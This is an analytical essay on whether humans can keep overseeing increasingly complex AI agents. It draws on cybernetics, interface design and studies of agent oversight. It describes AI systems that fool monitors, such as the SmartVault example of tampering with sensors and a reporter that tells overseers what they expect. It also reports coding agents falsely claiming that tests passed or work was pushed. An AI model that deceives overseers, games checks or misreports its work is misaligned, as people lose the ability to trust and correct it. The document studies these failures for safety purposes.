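Oversight can weaken because people lose attention or because they lose skill. Breaks and fewer prompts can help with lost attention, and a tester who overlooks a dangerous command after 50 prompts may catch it the next morning. Lost skill takes practice to regain, so a programmer who has forgotten how a database works won't recover that knowledge by resting. So far, the data from agents in use is mainly about attention.

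Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Claude Code users' shift from approving actions to interrupting them suggests that people do adapt, but nobody knows whether experienced users catch more serious mistakes than beginners.

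Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that reading an explanation takes attention that overseers lack, and that a fluent explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. They answer the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems.

They want developers to consider the overseer's attention when designing systems. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. These recommendations are consistent with the evidence, but most are untested on people who oversee agents.

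### Counting the errors people miss

Researchers have measured approvals, review times and interruptions because software records them automatically. They have rarely measured what share of serious errors people catch, which requires knowing how many serious errors occurred, including those nobody noticed.

A single user's record is little evidence of how well she catches serious errors. If one action in 10,000 contains a serious error and she approves 100 actions a day, she will meet one about every 100 working days. She could miss every one for a year without noticing that anything had gone wrong.

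Planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment, solves this problem, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for everyday work. An employer could give someone a break or more training after they miss a planted error, but could also use the results to rank staff. People who learn to spot planted errors also won't necessarily get better at finding real ones. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. Planting only a few errors may avoid this, but it gives less information about each person.

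Another method is to have two people review the same work independently and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the errors, there were about 30. Together the two found 18, so about 12 remain. The true number is higher if both tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

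A count should also separate errors that people stopped from errors they noticed only afterwards, perhaps too late to undo them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 documents, points where someone could stop it in six, and ways to recover from a mistake in two. They selected the documents deliberately and looked only at public ones, so the systems may have controls that the documents leave out.

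## Does growing complexity put oversight out of reach?

Developers could fix many of the faults in today's oversight, such as prompts that people click through and agents that nobody can stop in time. According to one argument, oversight would still fail in the end, because systems keep growing and people don't:

1. As a system matures, it takes more and more actions.
2. A person can handle only a limited number of concepts.
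3. So either each concept has to cover more actions, or the vocabulary outgrows the person.
4. The broader a concept is, the more differences that matter it hides.
5. To oversee a system, a person has to notice those differences and be able to change them.

Therefore, oversight eventually becomes nominal. The overseer still has a job title and an "approve" button, but no longer knows enough to use the button well.

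The conclusion goes further than the premises. If a concept hides more this year than last year, oversight has become worse, but it may still be good enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. That gap can grow for some time and stay within a safe margin, or it may already be too wide even if it isn't growing. Oversight would become nominal only if hidden differences kept accumulating and nothing else caught them.

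The first premise is also flawed because it is about the number of actions, when it should be about the number of *different* consequential changes. If an agent renames a million photos by one rule, an overseer who understands the rule and knows where it applies has little left to check. The overseer has far more work if the agent makes 200 bank transfers for 200 different reasons. Nobody knows whether the number of different consequential changes is growing as fast as the number of tool calls.

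### Finding one action and checking them all

Suppose that software files a system's actions under ten headings, each with ten subheadings, and so on. At five seconds per choice or inspection, the illustrative numbers are:

| Actions | Choices needed to reach any one | Inspections needed to check all | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 million | 6 | 1 million | About 1,400 hours |
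| 1 billion | 9 | 1 billion | About 160 years without a break |

A person can reach any one of a million actions in half a minute by making six choices, each among ten options. If the system grows tenfold, reaching an action takes only one more choice, but checking every action takes nine million more inspections. People can therefore operate systems that are far too large for them to check in full.

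An overseer can find a bad action in six choices only if they know where to look. Herbert Simon, an economist and early artificial intelligence researcher, described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because the person can solve one dial at a time.

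An overseer needs a quick way to find harmful actions. Suppose the software puts a warning mark on every heading that has an irreversible deletion beneath it. The overseer can then find the deletion among a million actions by looking at ten headings on each of six layers, or 60 in all. This works only for kinds of harm that someone has set up the software to detect.

For other kinds of harm, the overseer can check actions at random. An overseer who checks 500 random actions a day has a 1 percent chance of seeing a particular bad action if the system takes 50,000 actions a day, and a 0.01 percent chance if it takes 5 million. Random checks are therefore almost useless for catching a single disastrous action in a large system.

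They work better against faults that recur. If one action in 10,000 is bad and the overseer recognises bad actions on sight, the overseer will find one about every 20 days, regardless of the system's size. By then, a system that takes 50,000 actions a day will have taken about 100 bad ones, and a system that takes 5 million a day will have taken about 10,000. Growth therefore increases the damage done before such a fault is found, but doesn't delay its discovery.

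### Few words, many commands

People can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, but they can combine a small vocabulary into many commands. For example, a user who learns 60 concepts, made up of 20 verbs, 30 kinds of object and ten conditions, can form 6,000 possible commands, such as "archive invoices older than a year". The number of possible commands can therefore grow much faster than the vocabulary.

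Overseers can combine words into questions too. They can ask "Which of the files you deleted had no copy?" without a designer having to provide a button for that distinction. But they have to think of the question first. An overseer who doesn't suspect that an agent has sent payroll data to an outside service won't ask about it.

Organisations can also divide the work, as the team in the experiment with 174 vehicles did. If ten overseers each learn a different 100 concepts, together they know 1,000. But they have to share what they know, and ten people form 45 pairs. Simon pointed out that a person can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many people anyone can work with closely. Large organisations therefore have layers of managers, and whoever is at the top relies on summaries.

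Dividing the work can also hide harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose one overseer lets a hospital's agent publish diagnoses with birth dates and postcodes but no names, and another lets it publish a list of donors with their names, birth dates and postcodes. Each publication looks harmless, but anyone who has both can work out which donors were ill.

The limit on concepts is therefore real for one person at one moment, but it does not set a fixed limit for an organisation.

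### When broad concepts hide little

Broad concepts sometimes hide little that matters. In 1962, Simon described *nearly decomposable* systems, in which interactions are strong within components but weak between them. Each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on their behavior only in aggregate.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will have almost the same temperature after a few hours, while differences between rooms may take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. In a building with ten rooms of 20 cubicles each, ten room temperatures can replace 200 cubicle temperatures with almost no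 loss of information.

Many organisations work in a similar way. A director can respond to the news that purchasing is 5 percent over budget without knowing about each order.

But an overseer often cares about the exceptions. If a heater catches fire in one cubicle, a thermometer across the room will react late. "Room temperature" is accurate only while the cubicles are about equally warm, and the fire makes one much hotter than the rest.

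Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are rare among all the systems one can imagine but common in nature. He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch as a single unit, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex systems are therefore much more likely to arise if they consist of stable units.

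Software engineers also build programs from units they can test separately, but an agent's actions may not be separable. An agent with access to a password file and an email program can use both in a single step, even if engineers have carefully kept them apart.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's account of social systems significantly incomplete. In 1996, Simon still relied on hierarchy and near-decomposability, and did not adopt the assumptions of complex adaptive systems theory, which studies how many actors adapt to each other. This criticism is relevant to groups of AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged so many messages that describing each agent separately would probably have missed much of what happened.

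Simon himself raised the more worrying possibility that complex systems that are not hierarchical largely escape people's observation and understanding. If so, broad concepts may have succeeded so far partly because the systems people have managed to describe are mostly hierarchical.

### Why nobody reads what a compiler writes

A *compiler* translates a program into instructions for the processor. One line of a program can become dozens of instructions, which programmers rarely read. Programmers still kept control of their programs when they stopped writing processor instructions by hand, so broader concepts don't always hide more of what matters.

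Programmers can rely on compilers for several reasons. The definition of the programming language specifies what each line must do, so people can judge the translation against it. A given version of a compiler, with the same settings, normally translates the same program in the same way. Many people use the same compiler, and when one of them finds a mistake, the compiler's developers can correct it for everyone.

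Even a correct compiler can hide a difference that matters to a security reviewer. Suppose a programmer adds a line that overwrites a password in memory after the program has used it. To make the program faster, the compiler may remove this line, because nothing in the program reads that memory again. The program still produces the right results, and the language definition treats the two versions as equivalent, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker may find it.

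An AI agent that receives the request "free up some space" has no comparable definition to follow. The request doesn't specify which folders to delete, and the agent chooses its own steps and may choose differently next time. So years of good experience with compilers don't justify leaving an agent's work unchecked.

Designers can make agents somewhat more like compilers by limiting them to operations with known effects and by specifying some properties of the result. For example, the rule against deleting the only copy of a file specifies one property, but the choice of folders remains unspecified.

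### Translating between human and machine concepts

John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who wrote *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, considers translation between human and machine concepts the central problem in making AI do what people want. He imagines that computing power and data become so plentiful that software has a nearly perfect model of the physical world, down to the molecules. The software could predict almost anything, but it would not need the concept "tree", because it could predict more accurately from the molecules. People would still want things done to trees, so someone would have to translate between their concept of a tree and the software's model of molecules.

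Wentworth compares this to translating English into Korean. People can translate every sentence by hand, which is roughly what programmers do. They can point at trees and say "tree", but the listeners may not realise they are supposed to learn a language. They can pay for correct translations, but then they need a way to check them. An AI system could do the translating, but someone would first have to translate the instruction to translate what people mean, without the system's help.

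In a discussion of this argument, another researcher suggested that an undo button and slower actions would eliminate about 95 percent of the problem. Wentworth replied that most of the danger could be in the other 5 percent, because those are the rare cases that testing misses. He also thought that slowing a system enough for a person to double-check its work would make it too expensive to compete. "Reversible" is also a human concept, so it has to be translated like the others. The percentages are guesses, since neither researcher had data on how the danger is distributed.

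Unlike Wentworth's imagined software, current AI agents have learned from human writing and can use words such as "tree" and "temporary file". But a user and an agent can share a word and still disagree about what it covers. They may agree that 999 folders are temporary but disagree about the thousandth, where a colleague has stored a contract. The user will not notice the disagreement until the agent deletes that folder.

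Precise rules do not solve this problem. As Wentworth points out, an interpreter for the programming language Python always follows simple rules, but the programs it runs still surprise the people who wrote them.

### The law of requisite variety

The best-known mathematical result on the limits of control is the *law of requisite variety* (Ashby, 1956, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*). It comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Variety* here means the number of different possibilities.

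Ashby introduces the law of requisite variety as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no column contains the same outcome twice. To get the same outcome in a new row, the regulator then has to switch to a new column. After three rows it has used all three columns, so the fourth row has to bring a new outcome. Over all nine rows, there will be at least 9 / 3 = 3 different outcomes. In general,

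number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Suppose an operator faces 1,000 different faults but has only ten responses. Under the conditions of the game, at least 100 different results can occur, even if only one is acceptable. Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "1 man-power", but added that the future would have to test this.

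Ashby's law seems to support the argument against oversight, because the number of things that can go wrong grows while a person's capacity to respond does not. Ashby states that a regulator with a fixed capacity can achieve only a limited amount of regulation, however it is arranged internally. An ecologist or economist in this position has to decide which problems to leave alone.

But the law does not imply that a controller always needs as many responses as there are disturbances. In the game, no column contains the same outcome twice, which means that if the regulator always does the same thing, every disturbance leads to a different result. Real systems often absorb disturbances without any response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this *buffering* and subtracts it as a constant *K*:

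V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − *K*

It gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. These two actions are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment. Similarly, if stopping a machine always leaves it in the same safe state, a stop button is enough to respond to many different faults.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss ways to build effective controllers. Ashby partly agrees, writing that the law owes nothing to experiment and concerns only the possible arrangements of a table. The law therefore cannot show that a particular AI system is beyond control. Someone has to find out what can go wrong and which responses lead to which results.

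Ashby also argues that the difficulty of controlling a large system usually depends on the variety of the disturbances rather than the system's size. That variety may be smaller than it looks. If a thousand agents fail because they all depend on one broken server, the operator has only one fault to deal with.

Complexity is also easier to manage when disturbances repeat. Ashby's example is a water bath that has to stay at a constant temperature despite draughts, sunshine and cold objects. Over 400 disturbances, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. A machine can deal with every sequence if it has one correct response to each of the three disturbances.

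A standing rule for an agent works the same way, because a person decides once and software applies the decision every time. The person then has to oversee that software. This helps if the software is simpler or more predictable than the agent, as a thermostat is simpler than the weather. The benefit is less certain if the software is a second AI system.

### High automation with high control

Many engineers assumed that a machine can gain autonomy only if people lose control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, blames this assumption partly on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list, which runs from full human control to full automation. He proposes treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can be high in both.

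One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. The user previews the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen.

Another example concerns pain relief after surgery:

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within limits |
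| **High automation** | A machine chooses doses from sensor data | The patient asks for a dose, and the machine chooses a suitable amount and prevents overdoses |

In the design with a simple trigger, the device typically ignores further requests for six to ten minutes after each dose and limits the total over one to four hours. With a ten-minute pause, a patient can get at most six doses an hour, however often they squeeze. In the most advanced design, a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices. Its staff have to make sure that the limits suit each patient, but they don't have to review every squeeze, because the limits rule out the most dangerous sequences.

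These examples show that more automation does not always mean less control. They are weaker evidence that people can keep control of an AI agent as it grows more complex. A phone user judges one picture at a time and can retake a blurred one, whereas a single approved agent plan can lead to hundreds of tool calls, some irreversible.

Shneiderman accepts that some automation, such as airbags and pacemakers, leaves no time for human control. He places designs for complex, poorly understood tasks at the frontier of research. He also admits that the problems Bainbridge described, fading skill and attention, remain difficult. He calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a claim that a product is high in both is hard to disprove.

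### Judging by results

The argument also assumes that an overseer has to notice the differences inside each concept, which may be unnecessary for someone who can judge the results. The director of the drug company, for example, can judge a trial's results by having it repeated, and may not need to know which of a million steps led to them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise think people can govern AI systems without reviewing every action or understanding every computation, provided that other safeguards keep consequential activity within limits people can assess. Their paper is conceptual and does not test how well such safeguards work.

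However, results often come late. Ashby showed that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect, because if it held the result completely steady, it would have no information about what to correct. A thermostat has to let a room cool slightly before it turns on the heating. Judging by results therefore works well when small errors come before large ones and people can tolerate the small ones. An overseer can take warning from an agent's minor mistakes in a few invoices, but gets no warning if the agent's first mistake is to publish a secret manuscript.

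An overseer also usually sees only a display of the result. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with a thought experiment in which an AI system operates the many devices in a building called the SmartVault to protect a diamond. The system considers many possible sequences of actions and predicts what a camera would show after each. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, but they can judge the predicted videos. The system learns from their judgments and chooses actions whose videos look good.

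A video can show the diamond safely on its pedestal even if the actions behind it replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. Suppose 100 of the action sequences that produce such a video protect the diamond and ten only make it look safe. A system that chooses by the video alone has no basis for choosing one of the 100 over one of the ten.

The owner could install more cameras and other sensors. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all the sensors, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect against their own security system.

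They would rather ask the system what it knows. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must in some sense have taken the tampering into account. So one could train an additional component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they know the right answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

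This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the system has inferred about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on such cases cannot distinguish them. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the owner needs the truth. Mistakes in the training data make this worse by favoring the human simulator. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

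The SmartVault is a deliberately simplified story. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails, so their argument shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Milder mismatches already occur, as with the agents that reported unfinished tasks as complete, but checking the system itself exposed them. The diamond's owner could likewise enter the vault and test the stone, but by then a thief may have escaped with the real one.

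### Alice and Bob

*What Success Might Look Like* imagines human control of an extremely complex system. Alice runs a company whose AI system, SuperMind, is more capable than people at nearly everything, and she can't understand the details of its work. Her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, prepares models and demonstrations of what the company is doing. Alice spends hours questioning him, and Bob changes the models as she asks. They then settle on a few key decisions for her to make.

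The scenario depends on choosing the right level of abstraction. Alice knows that the company is building a very large data centre inside a mountain range, and she knows why, but she doesn't understand the equipment. She needs to know how SuperMind's work affects the things people care about, not the technical details, much as a customer can tell a product is broken without knowing how to make one. If she can't evaluate a result, she and the AI have to break the problem up differently until she can.

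In this scenario, Alice's concepts cover an enormous number of actions and she still makes the important decisions, which is a direct reply to the argument that oversight becomes nominal. But the scenario's premises include much of what is in dispute. In it, the technical problem of giving AI the intended goals is already solved, an international institution sets the rules for AI, and countries no longer feel threatened by each other. Bob, who is a direct translator in the terms of the SmartVault, also wants honest feedback and does not try to influence what people tell him.

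Other AI systems, built by a different company, check Bob's work. Charlie, a human, also questions Bob regularly, but he could not catch an AI system that intended to deceive him. In the scenario, almost certainly only another AI system could. Alice's attention matters in the long run, because the arrangement would eventually fail if everyone in her position stopped trying. But the AI systems would keep doing everything well for a long time, so nobody could tell from the company's results that she had stopped paying attention.

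## Interface designs that help people oversee more

In the imagined company, Bob helps Alice mainly by finding descriptions of the work that she can judge. Control room designers have long tried to build such descriptions into their displays.

### Displays that link several levels

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how operators find faults, described a plant at five levels in what he called an *abstraction hierarchy*. The table shows these levels for the vessel at the Milford Haven refinery that kept filling while its outlet valve was shut.

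| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the plant is for | Make fuel without hurting anyone |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances | As much liquid leaves the vessel as enters it |
| General function | Processes | Filling and draining |
| Component | The state of the equipment | The outlet valve is shut |
| Physical form | Location and appearance | Where the valve is and what it looks like |

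Each level describes the whole plant in different concepts. An operator can move up a level to see why a part matters, or down a level to see how the plant does something. Sorting the alarms at Milford Haven by equipment type alone would not have shown operators either of these things.

In 1992, Kim Vicente and Rasmussen proposed *ecological interface design*, which uses the hierarchy to make faults visible. The designer works out which laws hold when the plant is working properly, and draws them so that a fault appears as a mismatch. For example, if 12 litres a minute flow into a tank and 7 flow out, the tank should gain 5 litres a minute. A display can show this expected gain next to the actual one. If the tank gains only 2 litres a minute, either 3 litres a minute are leaking out or a gauge is wrong. The operator can see this even if nobody anticipated that particular leak.

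Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente tested the method in the 1990s on a simulated plant with two water tanks. A handful of people ran the plant over about six months. Some used a display that showed the plant's components and goals. Others used one that also showed the balances of mass and energy, and they noticed faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster. With so few participants, differences in skill could explain part of the result.

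The method fails if the sensors or the laws are wrong. A faulty flow meter makes an intact tank appear to leak. A fault that breaks none of the displayed laws stays hidden, as when the right amount of the wrong liquid enters the tank.

An AI agent's work obeys few such laws, but some bookkeeping rules apply. The number of files before a clean-up, plus those created, minus those deleted, must equal the number afterwards. If the agent reports 1,200 deletions and the disk has 1,250 fewer files, the report leaves out 50 deletions. But the totals would also match if the agent deleted 1,200 of the wrong files.

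According to TU Delft's *EID for UAV swarming*, current interfaces show drone operators the raw flight data of single aircraft, and operators must work out for themselves what the data means for the mission. This is probably impossible with a large swarm. The page asks whether a display could instead let the operator control the mission at the level of both the swarm and the single drone, but it doesn't report a test.

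A simpler way to link levels is an overall indicator that the operator can open to see the details beneath it (drill-down). *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets out design rules for the control rooms of Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory. "Comfort displays", which the whole crew can see, show the highest level of information. Operators respond to alarms, adjust the particle beam, and consult specialists about repairs they can't make themselves. The specialists share the operators' goals but need different information about their own equipment. The guide puts this information in separate tools or optional layers, so that it doesn't get in the operators' way.

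That division suits the driver and the mechanic from the transmission example, who need different displays of the same machine. The guide draws on interviews with operators and other staff, which can show what people need for their work but not how many faults they would miss.

Drill-down fails when nothing in the summary gives the operator a reason to look at the details. If 99 pumps run at 60 degrees and one at 160, the average is 61, which looks normal. Showing the hottest pump next to the average would solve this. But if the fault is vibration, a temperature display won't show it, however it combines the readings.

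### Reviewing plans and traces

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agents use a web browser, involves the user before, during and after a task. If someone asks it to buy museum tickets, they can edit its plan first, for example to make it use the museum's own website. While it works, they can take over the browser. An *action guard* prompts them for approval before a step that the agent can't undo, such as the payment. Afterwards, they can review the trace, screenshots and a summary.

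*Magentic-UI* (2025) tested this kind of cooperation on 162 tasks, with a language model in the user's place. In one version the simulated user was a more capable model than the agent, and in another it had extra information about the task. Such a test can show whether an agent uses help well, but not whether a person notices that the agent needs it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived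 at the right answer. Participants could edit the plan, watch the browser and read a trace of every step, but they found the trace long and repetitive.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. People recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the others. People used each summary on a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

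People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price. A flowchart shows that the steps are in a sensible order, which makes this kind of mistake easier to overlook.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each line of the checklist to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

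| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

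The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people using the new display caught no more wrong answers but rejected two fewer right ones, which accounts for the small gain in accuracy. With the new display, participants who caught a mistake did so about 40 seconds sooner, and those who missed one were more confident that the agent was right.

These results are uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The statistical ranges for accuracy and speed include no effect, and the range for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday use.

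The checklist had a weakness that may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist repeated the error with a green check mark that looked like verification.

The list of assumptions was more promising, because it included choices that are hard to see in a trace. In the aquarium task, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Participants in the later studies praised the list and also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found.

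A display can also help people understand a trace without helping them judge it. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what agents had done, and got 93 percent right with a new display and 80 percent with an existing one. Without one person's score of 50 percent, the existing display's average would have been about 84 percent. To answer the questions, people had to find key information in the trace. Someone can correctly report which website an agent used and still not realise that it was the wrong one.

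### Deciding when to call a person

With *escalation*, a system works alone and calls a person only for steps that are risky, irreversible or unusual. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the choice as a balance between the cost of interrupting someone and the risk of going ahead. One can write this as a rule. Call a person if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

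Here *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that the person would recognise the harm, *H* is the time lost to the harm and *c* is the time the call takes. If an action has a 1 percent chance of causing ten hours of repair work, and the person would recognise half of such actions, a call saves three minutes of repair work on average, so it is worth making if it takes one minute but not if it takes five.

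Most systems can't calculate these values exactly, so a designer sets a threshold on an estimate of risk. The threshold determines the number of *false calls*, where the action was harmless, and *missed calls*, where a harmful action went ahead without a call. The invented numbers below are for 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful.

| Threshold | Calls | False calls | Missed calls | Harmful actions the person recognises when called | Harmful actions stopped |
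|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 291 | 1 | 20% of 9 | About 2 |
| Medium | 70 | 63 | 3 | 80% of 7 | About 6 |
| High | 10 | 6 | 6 | 90% of 4 | About 4 |

If 300 calls wear the person out, the low threshold stops the fewest harmful actions, even though it flags all but one of them. The assumption that *d* falls as calls increase is plausible, because people in Anthropic's test with planted commands caught a smaller share of them after many prompts. How fast *d* falls probably depends on the job, so a designer would have to measure it before choosing a threshold.

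If an escalation system used Anthropic's automatic check, it would fail to call a person for the 11 percent of planted commands that the check let through. Since every planted command was dangerous, the test did not measure how often the system would call a person unnecessarily.

A simple rule is to call a person for every irreversible command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched 355,942 actions by coding agents for commands that, for example, delete whole folders or discard unsaved changes, and found 1,148 (0.3 percent). A session typically had 59 actions, so this rule would produce about one call every five sessions. Many of those calls would concern worthless temporary folders. The same search would miss an email containing confidential data.

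Escalation also fails when harm builds up from small steps. An agent that has to ask before paying more than 1,000 euros can make ten payments of 900 euros without asking. A limit on the day's total would catch this, but no threshold for single actions will catch a pattern like the correspondence agent's refusals of students.

The system also needs a rule for what to do until the person answers. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which teams of AI agents write software together. When people tried its interfaces, the agents kept working while the person read the evidence, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled the question before the person answered. Pausing the whole team prevented this, but then every agent had to wait for one person.

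A compromise is to hold back only irreversible actions and let the rest continue. Du and colleagues also mention deadlines after which another member of the team may decide. For an irreversible action, such a deadline would defeat the purpose of asking someone, because not answering would have the same effect as agreeing.

People also need to step in when the system hasn't alerted them. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) propose that interfaces for systems that normally run by themselves should show the available ways to intervene without demanding attention, make it easy to reverse both the system's actions and the person's, and make clear who controls what. They think an intervention should normally end by itself. Their example is truck drivers who switch off automatic distance braking, forget to switch it back on and later cause accidents. A control that suspended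 the braking for one minute would avoid this. They base these principles on argument and examples, not on an experiment.

### AI systems that summarise other AI systems

When many agents work at once, even the important calls and reports may be too much for one person. Du and colleagues tried three ways of connecting a person to a team of agents.

In the *direct* version, the person joins the team like any other member. They can see tasks, reviews, test results and the team's rules, but have to work out for themselves what is blocked and who is responsible. In the *transparent liaison* version, an AI "secretary" helps with messages and delegated work, but the person still sees most of the team's records and has to interpret them. In the *liaison-first* version, the person mainly deals with the secretary and can open the records behind a summary when needed.

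The liaison-first secretary sends updates that need no action, asks for decisions that need human judgement, and explains its summaries on request. It also interprets what the person says. For example, it may turn "I do not trust this result" into a request for more evidence, or "always review these changes" into a proposal for a permanent rule. The system records the person's words, the secretary's interpretation and the work that followed, so there is a record of any misinterpretation.

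Four members of the research team who had not worked on the system tried the two versions with a secretary. All four found the liaison-first version easier to follow. This is weak evidence, because the testers were the designers' colleagues and an interface can be easy to follow because it leaves out what matters. Nobody measured whether the testers missed problems that the secretary failed to mention. Du and colleagues also warn that heavy filtering can hide important disagreements.

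The overseer now needs grounds to trust both the agents' work and the secretary's summary of it. If the secretary bases the summary on what the agents report about themselves, it will repeat their omissions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured what such self-reports omit by comparing coding agents' final messages with the logs of 5,115 sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. When a language model reconstructed the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

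The first figure sounds worse than it is. A typical report made four claims about a session of 59 actions, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even an honest report of that length could cover at most 7 percent of the log. A report that listed every file the agent had opened would also be a poor summary. The study does not show how many of the omitted actions were consequential, which is what an overseer needs to know.

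The study also found that a report's completeness is only a weak sign of whether the work has problems. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions, after controlling for session and report length.

False claims are a more serious problem than short reports. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. Simple text matching couldn't settle these 99 claims, so the share of unsupported claims in ordinary reports is probably lower.

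When the agent had departed from its original plan, the reports also resembled the plan more and the agent's actions less. A user who approved the plan might therefore read a report that fits it and not learn of the change. But part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured resemblance. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence that matches the plan also matches the log, so a report can't resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the log. That result is possible only when the agent departs from the plan.

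These figures don't measure whether a separate secretary would do better than agents that describe their own work. An overseer is better off if the secretary works from logs that the agents don't write and links each claim to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating actions and outcomes differently. The claim "I edited the file" should link to the edit, and "all tests pass" should link to the test run. If there was no test run, the interface can mark the claim as unverified.

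Links help the overseer catch false claims but not omissions, because a missing sentence has no link to click. To find omissions, she has to start from the log. She could take 60 consequential actions at random and look for each one in the summaries. If she finds all 60, she can be about 95 percent confident that the secretary omits fewer than 5 percent of such actions. That may be good enough for routine work, but she learns little about rare kinds of action that weren't in the sample. Someone also has to decide, without asking the secretary, which actions are consequential.

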